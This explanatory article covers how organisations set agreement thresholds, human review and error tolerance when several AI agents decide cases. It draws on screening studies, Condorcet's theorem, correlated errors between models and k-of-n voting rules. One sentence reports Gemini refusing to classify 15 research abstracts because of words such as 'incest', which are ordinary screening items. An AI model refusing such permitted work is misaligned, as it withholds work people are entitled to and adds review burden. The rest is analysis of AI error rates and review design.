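# Choosing a trust threshold for decisions made by several AI agents: how much agreement and how much human review to require

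## The three quantities an organisation has to set

Some organisations give the same case to several AI agents. If enough of the agents agree, the organisation acts on their answer without human review; otherwise, a person decides. Each agent is a large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, together with its instructions and its access to the case file. The case might be a refund claim, a research abstract that may or may not belong in a medical review, or a conversation that needs a label. The organisation has to decide how much agreement is enough, how many decisions people will check, and what error rate is acceptable.

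### How a case moves through the system

A systematic review, which surveys all the research on one question, begins with sorting a long list of titles and abstracts, most of them irrelevant. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, gave most of the sorting to three LLMs from different companies. People first labelled 471 of the 2,514 records and settled their disagreements, which gave the team known answers to test the models on. All three models then labelled each of the other 2,043 records, with the same instructions and without receiving each other's answers. A spreadsheet compared the labels. All three matched on 1,647 records, and the shared label took effect. People reviewed the remaining 396.

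The *agreement level* is the share of agents that give the same answer on a case. The *acceptance rule* is the agreement level at which a decision takes effect without human review, which here was three of three. A decision that meets this rule is an *accepted decision*. The *automation rate* is the share of all cases that end in an accepted decision, which was 81% for these 2,043 records.

Of the 396 records sent to people, 15 were sent because Google's Gemini had refused to classify them over words such as "incest", not because the models disagreed. An acceptance rule therefore has to cover missing answers. Under unanimity, a missing answer sends the case to a person, but under a four-of-five rule the organisation must decide whether four matching answers and a refusal are enough to accept the case. Retrying resolves some refusals and failures, and the system in *Scientific Coding with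 Large Language Models* (2026) makes up to three attempts to get a valid judgment.

That system also uses a model where Hilkenmeier and colleagues use people. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 judge each case independently, and GPT-6 Astra settles any case on which their labels differ. One reason to use a model is volume. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), three AI judges were unanimous on 75.1% of about 2.46 million labels, leaving 611,710 to settle, far more than a research team could read. However, a fourth model can repeat the mistakes of the first three.

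### A running example

In this example, a firm uses five agents to decide 10,000 refund claims a month. All the figures are invented. Each agent answers "approve" or "refuse", so at least three always agree. A decision is "wrong" if the majority's answer is wrong.

| Agents that agree | Claims a month | Share wrong | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 7,000 | 2% | 140 |
| 4 of 5 | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |
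| 3 of 5 | 1,500 | 30% | 450 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 7.4% | 740 |

A human review costs $5 and an error that nobody catches costs $200. These costs determine which reviews are worth paying for. Reviewers correct 80% of the wrong decisions that reach them, a share called the *catch rate*.

The firm can fill in the first two columns on its first day by counting votes. The other two are error rates, which it can learn only by checking a sample of cases against the right answers.

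Finding the right answer can take work. When Hilkenmeier and colleagues had three people label a first batch of 249 records, the three agreed so poorly that the team had to refine its criteria and label another 222. In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) rechecked some of the answers that two human reviewers and an adjudicator had settled on for 1,020 abstracts of clinical trials. The reviewers had only been asked whether each trial tested a drug, yet 38 of the human answers were wrong.

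### What the firm sets

The firm first sets the agreement level, which can be five, four or three matching votes. It then sets a *review rate*, the share of all cases that a person checks, which has two parts. *Referral review* is human review of the cases that fail the acceptance rule. *Audit review* is human review of a random sample of accepted decisions to measure how many are wrong. If the firm requires unanimity and audits 350 of its 7,000 accepted decisions, its review rate is 33.5%, of which 30 points are referral and 3.5 are audit. The audit would find only about seven wrong decisions even with perfect reviewers, so it is nearly useless for removing errors. But it lets the firm estimate the error rate among the 7,000 accepted claims, which the 3,000 referral reviews cannot do.

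*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) shows how many failures an organisation can miss if people review only the cases on which AI judges disagree. Two AI judges labelled 4,529 responses from AI tutors, marking whether the tutor had given in to a student's mistaken view. People reviewed all 530 responses on which the judges disagreed and found 520 cases of giving in. They also reviewed a random 100 on which the judges agreed, and overturned the judges' label on 10 of the 98 usable ones (10.2%). If that small sample is typical, there were roughly 400 more failures among the responses on which the judges agreed, compared with the 520 found where they disagreed.

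The *error tolerance* is the highest error rate the organisation chooses to accept for a class of decisions. The organisation compares it with the *accepted-error rate*, the measured share of accepted decisions that are wrong. Both must use the same denominator. Under unanimity, 140 of the 7,000 accepted decisions are wrong, which is 2.0%. The 3,000 referred claims contain another 600 errors, of which reviewers correct 480 and miss 120. So 260 wrong decisions take effect each month, which is 2.6% of all claims. A 2% tolerance is therefore met as a share of accepted decisions but not as a share of all claims.

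Error rates can also differ between classes of decisions. Hilkenmeier and colleagues later compared 2,049 unanimous labels with human ones and found 46 differences, about 2%. But 44 of the 46 were among the 279 records that the models had labelled relevant (16%), and two were among the 1,770 labelled irrelevant. (For most of these records the human label came from one person, so some of the differences may be that person's mistakes.) This pattern suits a literature review, because a reader can discard an irrelevant paper later but will never see a relevant one that the screening excluded. A refund firm might set separate tolerances for wrongly paid and wrongly refused claims, since only wrong refusals anger customers.

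### Why fixing one constrains the others

With the same five agents and the same claims, each acceptance rule brings its own error rate and its own pile of referrals:

| Acceptance rule | Automation rate | Accepted-error rate | Referral reviews a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 70% | 2.0% (140 of 7,000) | 3,000 |
| At least four agree | 85% | 3.4% (290 of 8,500) | 1,500 |
| At least three agree | 100% | 7.4% (740 of 10,000) | 0 |

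Suppose the firm allows at most 2.5% of accepted decisions to be wrong. It must then require all five agents to agree and pay for 3,000 referral reviews. If it has reviewers for only 1,500 claims, it has to accept decisions that at least four agents agree on, and 3.4% of accepted decisions will be wrong even if its policy sets a lower limit. To reach 2.5% with 1,500 reviews, it would need different agents or easier claims.

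The averages in the table also obscure the higher error rate among the claims that a looser rule adds. Moving from five votes to four raises the accepted-error rate by only 1.4 points, but 10% of the 1,500 added claims are wrong.

Courvoisier and colleagues measured the same trade-off with real models. On the drug question, they tried every combination of three to seven models from a pool of eight small ones, and withheld a decision unless a set number of models gave the same answer. With three models and a two-vote rule, the median combination answered 99.8% of the abstracts and got 92.9% of those right. Requiring all three to agree raised accuracy to 98.2% but cut the share answered to 76.1%. Requiring four votes out of five gave 97.8% accuracy and answered 86.6% of the abstracts, about ten points more than three out of three with almost the same accuracy. These accuracies may be somewhat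 too high, because the researchers rechecked the human answers only where at least four models had agreed on a different one, so corrections could only move the answer key towards the models' answers. The person rechecking could also read the models' explanations, which may have influenced the corrections.

An organisation can also set its error tolerance first and see how much automation that allows. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, did this with a single small model, accepting answers that scored above a threshold and sending the rest to a person. Their best confidence score came from a classifier that they trained on the model's internal state. If 90% of the accepted answers had to be right, it could accept 85.5% of all answers. At 95% the share fell to 62.1%, and at 97% to 38.2%. On six sets of questions that the classifier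 had not trained on, it could accept only 20.7% at the 95% target, so an organisation cannot expect another's threshold to give it the same error rate.

### Agreement, accuracy, confidence and kappa

Agreement, the number of matching answers, can differ widely from accuracy, the share of answers that are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the question results, at least 80% of the model's answers were the same, but these majority answers were wrong 48% of the time. A rule that accepted answers at 80% agreement would have accepted all of those wrong answers. A smaller version of the model gave less consistent answers (82% agreement on average, against 89%) but was right slightly more often. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, and repeated answers from one model are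 a weaker check than answers from five different agents.

An agent's stated confidence is a separate measure, a number that the agent attaches to its own answer. It is convenient because it needs only one agent. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, then let them keep the answer or replace it with "I don't know". The rating predicted that choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On a labelled scale, four models without extended reasoning rated a right answer above a wrong one in only 53% to 65% of random pairings, where chance would give 50%. In the experiments of Alves and Vermeersch, no answers could be automated using the model's own score at any of the three accuracy targets. They used a very small model. Larger models can do better, but their confidence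 scales differ from one model to another. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had several models label teachers' messages. When Claude Opus 4.8 reported a confidence of at least 0.9, human coders had chosen the same label 83% of the time, compared with 17% in its lowest confidence band. GPT-4o never reported more than 0.9, so requiring a confidence above 0.9 would have sent all its labels to a person.

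Cohen's kappa is a statistic for how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which they agree and p<sub>e</sub> the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians read 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. Two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of traces, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

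With more than two raters, the usual method averages agreement over all pairs. Two of the refund firm's agents, picked at random, agree on every unanimous claim, on 60% of the four-to-one splits and on 40% of the three-to-two splits. That also comes to 85% overall. If every agent approves half the claims, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. Kappa drops to about 0.17 if every agent approves nine claims in ten, because chance agreement rises to 82%, even though the vote counts and error rates in the firm's table could be identical in both situations. Kappa depends heavily on how varied the cases are, and it describes a panel over a whole batch of them, so the firm cannot use it to decide whether to accept a particular claim.

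Kappa helps show when a high agreement percentage is misleading. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges with human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and found raw agreement 33 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap may come from ties, which the raw percentage leaves out.

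The meaning of a kappa also depends on who the raters were. Norman and colleagues compared each judge with people. A kappa between agents corrects for chance matches but not for shared errors, the mistakes that several agents make on the same case more often than chance would produce. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, on a chance-corrected measure. The AI judges' agreement reflected a pattern common to the models, which did not match the humans' judgment.

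## What agreement between agents shows about correctness

An acceptance rule treats agreement between agents as evidence that an answer is right. Agreement is extremely strong evidence if each agent does better than chance, the agents make their mistakes independently, and the case has a right answer. AI agents' mistakes are far from independent, and sometimes the other two conditions don't hold either.

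### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the argument in 1785. Take an odd number n of voters facing a yes/no question. Each is right with probability p, and a mistake by one voter makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(n, i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−i</sup>, summed over every i above n/2,

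where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i voters out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises as the jury grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half, it sinks towards 0.

Five agents that are each right 80% of the time will all be right on 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 32.8%, of cases and all wrong on 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.032%. A yes/no question leaves no other way to be unanimous, so a unanimous answer is right 32.8 / (32.8 + 0.032) = 99.9% of the time. The same arithmetic covers the other splits:

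| Vote | Share of cases | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 25.6% | 80.0% |

The odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of its lead in votes, where p is each agent's chance of being right. With p = 0.8, each vote of lead multiplies the odds by four, so a 3–2 majority is exactly as likely to be right as a single agent.

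These percentages average over both answers, and the rarer answer is less likely to be right. Suppose only one claim in 100 should be refused. Five votes to refuse multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, so the refusal is right about 91% of the time.

The refund firm's invented figures are far from this ideal. Its average agent is right on 87.8% of claims. Five independent agents of that accuracy would be unanimous and wrong on one claim in 37,000, or roughly one every four months, while the firm's agents are unanimous and wrong on 140 claims a month.

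### Cases that most agents get wrong

An agent can beat chance on average and still do worse than chance on a particular kind of case. If each of five agents is right on only 40% of claims involving a gift bought abroad, their majority is right on 32% of them and a unanimous answer is wrong 88% of the time, and adding more agents makes both figures worse.

A small share of hard claims can make unanimous answers wrong far more often than Condorcet's formula predicts. Suppose five agents are each right on 98% of easy claims, which make up 90% of the total, and on 40% of the hard claims that make up the rest. Each agent's overall accuracy is 92.2%, and putting that figure into the formula gives one wrong answer in about 230,000 unanimous ones. The real rate is nearly 1%, almost all of it from the hard claims. This happens even if the agents share no training and never communicate, because the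 same claims are hard for all of them.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Real models share much more than that, since they learn from much the same text. Kohli (2026) measured the effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and labelled the second sentence in each pair as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. On average, the models matched it about 68% of the time.

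If nine judges with these error patterns had erred independently, their majority would have been correct on about 94% of the pairs. The real panel was correct on 72.0%, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Identifying the best model requires known answers, so an organisation without them could not have made that choice. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and correct on 90.9% of those. Their error rate on unanimous verdicts was therefore 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

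Kohli measured the overlap by marking each judge's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then computing the ordinary correlation coefficient, φ, between each pair of judges. The coefficient is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they miss exactly the same items. It averaged 0.391 across pairs.

A formula from survey sampling turns φ into an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent agents that would carry as much information as the actual panel. If one vote has variance σ², the average of k independent votes has variance σ²/k. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ. The number of independent votes with that same variance is

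effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

This gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent votes, for Kohli's nine judges. Five agents with the same φ would count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.391), or 1.95 votes, and a panel of any size with that φ would count as fewer than 1/0.391, or 2.6. The refund firm's table implies a φ of about 0.30 if its agents are equally accurate, so its five agents are equivalent to 2.3 independent votes.

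The obvious remedies did little. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers all left the panel at about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456. Keeping only the best model from each developer left seven judges equivalent to 1.9 votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

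Some of the overlap may come from the ambiguity of many of the sentence pairs. When 49 out of 100 people chose another label, a model that gives that label too has hardly made a mistake. But Kohli also ran the panel on a task with fixed answers, choosing the better of two chatbot responses. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, and the effective number of votes was still 2.0.

### All wrong, and wrong in the same way

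A unanimity rule lets an error through only if every agent gives the same wrong answer. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items but unanimous on only 29 of them. On the other 22, the judges split between the two wrong labels, so a unanimity rule would have sent those items to a person. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so agents that are all wrong always agree.

More answer options help less than they might, because models that err tend to pick the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had missed. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did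 so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, so comparing their answers would almost never reveal an error they shared.

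Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model chose the right answer on 300 of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

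The *all-wrong rate*, the share of cases on which every agent errs, therefore gives only an outer limit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured it on several tasks with models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Task | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 67 models | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming, 18 models | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
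| Graduate science, multiple choice, 52 models | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, free answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

In science, the result depended on the question format. When the same 79 questions were multiple-choice, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. With dozens of models and four options, some model is likely to pick the right answer by luck, so the zero in that row is not reassuring for a firm with five agents.

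No vote can be right when every agent is wrong, so the accuracy of any voting rule is at most 100% minus the all-wrong rate, or 94.8% for the mathematics questions. Actual votes stayed well below such limits. Chen tried all 455 ways of picking three models from a pool of 15, and on a hard set of questions the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three. If a panel accepts only unanimous answers, the share of all cases that it wrongly accepts cannot exceed the all-wrong rate. But this limit is higher for a small panel than Chen's figures suggest, because five models are more likely to all be wrong than 67 are.

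One advantage of free answers is that two agents that are both wrong may still disagree, so an acceptance rule can catch the error. Two agents that both misjudge a refund claim will always agree if they can only approve or refuse it. If they must also name the amount to pay, they may name different amounts, and the claim goes to a person.

### Why pairwise correlations cannot give the answer

It would be convenient to measure φ once and calculate how often the whole panel will be wrong together. Chen proved that this is impossible for three or more agents. A small invented example shows why. Two panels of three agents each decide 100 yes/no cases:

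| Agents wrong on the case | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 56 |
| One | 12 | 36 |
| Two | 24 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 8 |

In both panels, each agent is wrong on 20 cases and each pair of agents is wrong together on eight. The correlation between two agents' errors (φ) is therefore 0.25 in both, and each panel has two effective votes. Both panels are also unanimous on 64 cases and split on 36. But Panel A's unanimous answers are all right, while one in eight of Panel B's is wrong. Because the vote counts and correlations are the same for both panels, the organisation has to check unanimous answers against known ones to tell the panels apart.

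The effective number of votes is therefore a useful warning about a panel, but putting it into Condorcet's formula does not give the error rate of unanimous decisions. Panel A is safer than Panel B under unanimity but worse under simple majority rule, where it is wrong on 24 cases compared with Panel B's eight.

In Chen's data, a statistical model that used every pairwise correlation among the 67 AI models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics questions. They all failed on 5.2%, but that was only 17 questions, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. In random subsets of the models, a simpler version of the calculation was accurate for pairs but increasingly underestimated how often all the models failed together as the group grew.

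### Multiplying error rates

Some designs explicitly assume that agents make errors independently. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had two models transcribe entries from old French medical directories and accepted every field on which they matched. Yi argued that this was safe because the rate of joint errors is at most the product of the two models' error rates. For error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, that is about 0.4%, or fewer than one field in 250.

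Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the exact relation. If two models err at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation ρ (the same quantity as φ), then both are wrong on a share of cases equal to

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ √( p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) ).

The product of two models' error rates is an upper limit on their joint error rate, the share of cases where both err, only if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is zero or negative. If ρ is positive, the product is a lower limit. The upper limit is then the smaller of the two error rates, reached when the weaker model repeats every mistake of the stronger. For models that err on 10% and 5% of cases, the product is 0.5% and the upper limit is 5%. With Kohli's average correlation, the joint error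 rate would be 3.1%, six times the product.

Yi's bound has some slack because two faulty transcriptions get through only if they match letter for letter. A modest correlation between their errors could therefore use up that slack without breaking the bound. A yes/no decision has no such slack, because two wrong answers always match.

Yi also added a second pair of models, with a person settling disagreements within each pair, and compared the two results. Multiplying all four error rates predicts about one surviving error in 27,000 fields, but in the detailed test of 380 fields, one shared misreading passed both layers. The name "Taibout" was broken across two lines with a hyphen, and three of the four models read it as "Taitbout". The first pair agreed on that spelling, while the second pair disagreed and the person settling it chose the same wrong spelling. The test's other remaining error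 was an accent so faint that three models missed it. One page is too little to establish an error rate, but both errors came from misleading print, and a fifth model reading the same page could have made the same mistakes.

The formula also shows what reduces shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models with public weights to judge factual claims. After adjustment for a tendency to answer yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. The product of their error rates accounted for 9.3 points of this, and correlation for 4.0. Using more accurate agents reduces the first, larger term. Choosing models from different families affects only the second, and the gain was slight. When the researchers read verdicts from the models' internal states, mixing families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method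 of reading those states, mixing families raised shared errors from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### The same problem in engineering

Engineers had met this problem decades earlier. Some hoped to make critical software safe by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

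Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a theoretical reason the year before. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. The chance that two versions both fail on it is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. In the earlier example of easy and hard claims, two agents would both be wrong on 0.6% of claims if their errors were independent, but they are both wrong on 3.6%.

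How hard people find a case explains little of the overlap in AI models' errors. When Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much the human labellers disagreed, this accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting, or 13.5% with finer groups. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its agents will fail together on the cases its staff find hard.

Safety engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for a single event that disables several backups at once. Suppose a plant has two pumps and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a lost power supply or a faulty repair procedure, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. In 2011 the tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant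 disabled all but one of its backup diesel generators.

Chen's explanation for the all-wrong rate has the same form. Suppose that on a share π of cases every model is wrong, and that on the rest each model errs independently at rate α. The share of cases on which m models are all wrong is then π + (1 − π)α<sup>m</sup>. With π at 2% and α at 10%, this share is 3.0% for two models and 2.0% for five, and it is still about 2.0% for twenty.

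The Colombian law test provides examples of these causes. Among the ten hardest questions, two concerned a government resolution that the models had not received, and one turned on a court ruling issued after their training. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, which models tend to avoid, and one question contained a mistake. In a refund system, a missing delivery record could mislead all five agents in the same way, and preventing that error would require obtaining the record rather than adding a sixth agent.

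### One model agreeing with itself

Running one model several times is cheaper than running several models, but agreement among its answers is weaker evidence that they are correct. In a test on one set of hard questions, Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model, against 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the formula above, five repeated answers are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes, and answers from five different models to 1.9. Votes among three different models were about 2.7 points more accurate than votes among three answers from the best model.

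Ding found that GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, was wrong on 48% of the science questions it answered with at least 80% agreement. In a smaller check, Ding had three newer models answer each of 48 questions ten times. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 20% and Claude Opus 4.7 36%. Opus was the most consistent of the three but less accurate than Sonnet. These models are no longer current, and the best model in Chen's pool answered 85% of such questions correctly, so the 48% doesn't indicate the error rate a firm would see today. However, the gap between consistency and accuracy persisted in the newer models, which came from a different developer.

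Part of the consistency came from the positions of the options in the list. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions. A firm that runs one model several times could vary the order of the options and documents between runs, so that a preference for a position shows up as disagreement.

Using a model from a second developer protected only partly against shared errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of the 46 questions that Ding could compare, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models missed six questions together, although a few questions in this set appear to have faulty answer keys.

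### When the right answer is in dispute

The third premise holds easily in arithmetic but less easily in work that calls for judgment. Liu and colleagues had five models and three human coders tag teachers' messages with topics from a list of 72. The human coders had also assigned 12.2% of the tags that only one model assigned, 22.4% of those that two models assigned, 31.4% for three, 48.5% for four and 63.0% for all five.

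If the human tags are correct, a unanimous panel of models was wrong 37% of the time. But an education expert also compared sets of tags without knowing who had produced them. When a person's tags differed from a model's and the expert had a preference, the expert chose the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%. On some topics, the people had agreed on too narrow a reading. The expert endorsed the tag for English-language skills 61% of the time when a model had applied it and 30% when a person had. So the models probably had the better answer in some of the 37% of cases. This conclusion rests on one expert's judgment, and another expert might have sided with the people more often.

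Agents can also agree by leaving out the same thing. Of the tags that the human coders had used, 32% were not assigned by any of the five models. A rule that counts votes for a tag would never have flagged those omissions.

A firm may promise refunds for items returned "within a reasonable time." Five agents may all consider 40 days reasonable while the firm's own staff are divided. The agents' agreement then shows how the models interpret the policy, not whether their decisions are correct. The firm has to decide what the policy means before it can count errors.

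### What agreement is still good for

Agreement doesn't have to imply 99.9% accuracy to be useful, because it still helps separate better decisions from worse ones. Kohli's judges were right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the others, and the split items held about 90% of the panel's errors. In Ding's main study, agreement and correctness were positively correlated in all twelve comparisons of model and task, though weakly, with coefficients from 0.20 to 0.59. In the tagging study, human endorsement was five times as high for tags that five models agreed on as for tags that only one model chose.

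To decide where its reviewers should look, a firm mostly needs to sort claims by how likely they are to be wrong. In the refund example, the 3,000 split claims are 30% of the total and contain 600 of the 740 errors. A reviewer is ten times as likely to find a wrong decision in a split claim as in a unanimous one, even though the agents are worth only 2.3 votes. But the firm would be wrong to assume, without measuring it, that the error rate among unanimous claims is close to zero.

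Measuring disagreement also takes little computation. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a method in which a second model reads the first model's answer once, without writing its own, and software records the probability it assigns to each word. On a broad multiple-choice test, when a wrong answer was paired at random with a right one, the second model rated the wrong one as less probable 73% of the time. A measure of the first model's own uncertainty identified the wrong answer in 59% of pairs. The second model did not need to be the stronger one. However, all the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and on a trivia test the first model's own uncertainty often worked as well or better.

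Checking for disagreement still misses many errors. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues on models' internal states, a second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. The team also found that it could expose some of the shared errors without known answers by giving both models each statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. A refund firm could do the same by asking in one run whether to approve a refund claim and in another whether to refuse it. In the models' written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses an error when both models accept the false statement and reject its opposite, and a model trained to avoid contradicting itself will make mostly errors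 of that kind.

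## Majority, unanimity or veto: choosing the voting rule

A *k-of-n rule* approves a claim if at least k of n agents vote to approve it. With five agents, k = 3 is a simple majority and k = 5 is unanimity. Raising k lets fewer bad claims through but sends more good claims to human review. The best k depends on how often the agents miss the same bad claim and on which mistake does more harm.

### Raising the number of votes

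Suppose three agents check refund claims, and a person decides any claim that fails the rule. Each agent spots a bad claim 90% of the time and wrongly flags a good one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must approve, a bad claim gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.1% of the time. But a good claim avoids review only when no agent flags it, so 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 27.1% of good claims go to a person. If two approvals are enough, a bad claim gets through when exactly two agents miss it (3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%), a total of 2.8%. By the same arithmetic, 2.8% of good claims go to a person.

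All three agents may also miss a bad claim together, perhaps because its file lacks a document. If the chance of this is 1%, the share of bad claims approved under unanimity rises from 0.1% to about 1.1% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001).

| Approvals required | Bad claims approved if mistakes are independent | Bad claims approved with 1% shared misses | Good claims referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
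| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 27.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 41.0% |

No voting rule can catch the 1% of bad claims that every agent misses. Requiring approval from all three agents instead of two of three cuts wrong approvals by 2.7 percentage points. Requiring five of five cuts them by only another 0.1 points and sends 41% of good claims to people instead of 27%. Four of five approves slightly fewer bad claims than three of three and refers far fewer good ones, but the firm has to run two more agents.

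Shared misses can make a unanimous approval less trustworthy than a split one. Li and Hai (2026) showed in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that this can happen when agents' errors are more closely linked on bad cases than on good ones. In the example with five agents, 59% of good claims and 1.0% of bad ones get five approvals, a ratio of 59 to 1. Exactly four approvals go to 33% of good claims but only 0.045% of bad ones, a ratio of more than 700 to 1, because a single objection rules out the shared miss. The example is extreme, since its shared misses always fool every agent. Kohli's nine judges were right more often when unanimous than when split, so a firm should check that split approvals are more reliable in its own labelled cases before relying on this pattern.

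### When one mistake is worse than the other

If 500 of 10,000 claims are bad, requiring all three agents to approve a claim, instead of two of three, stops about 13 more bad claims and flags about 2,300 more good ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if approving a bad claim does at least 170 times as much harm as flagging a good one. Flagging a good claim does little harm if it leads to a quick review, and much more if it leads to a wrongful refusal.

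Li and Hai proved the general version for panels that either accept or reject every case. As wrong approvals become more common or more harmful relative to wrong refusals, the best k rises or stays the same. They then tested the idea on 174,384 votes by 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They used half the items to estimate each model's error rates and choose k, and the other half to measure the results. On an index that weights the two kinds of error by harm, majority voting scored a loss of 60.25. Choosing k based on these weights and the models' error rates, while assuming independent errors, cut the loss to 52.50. Also allowing for shared errors cut it to 50.77. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from accounting for the harm of each kind of error and the models' separate error rates on good and bad cases.

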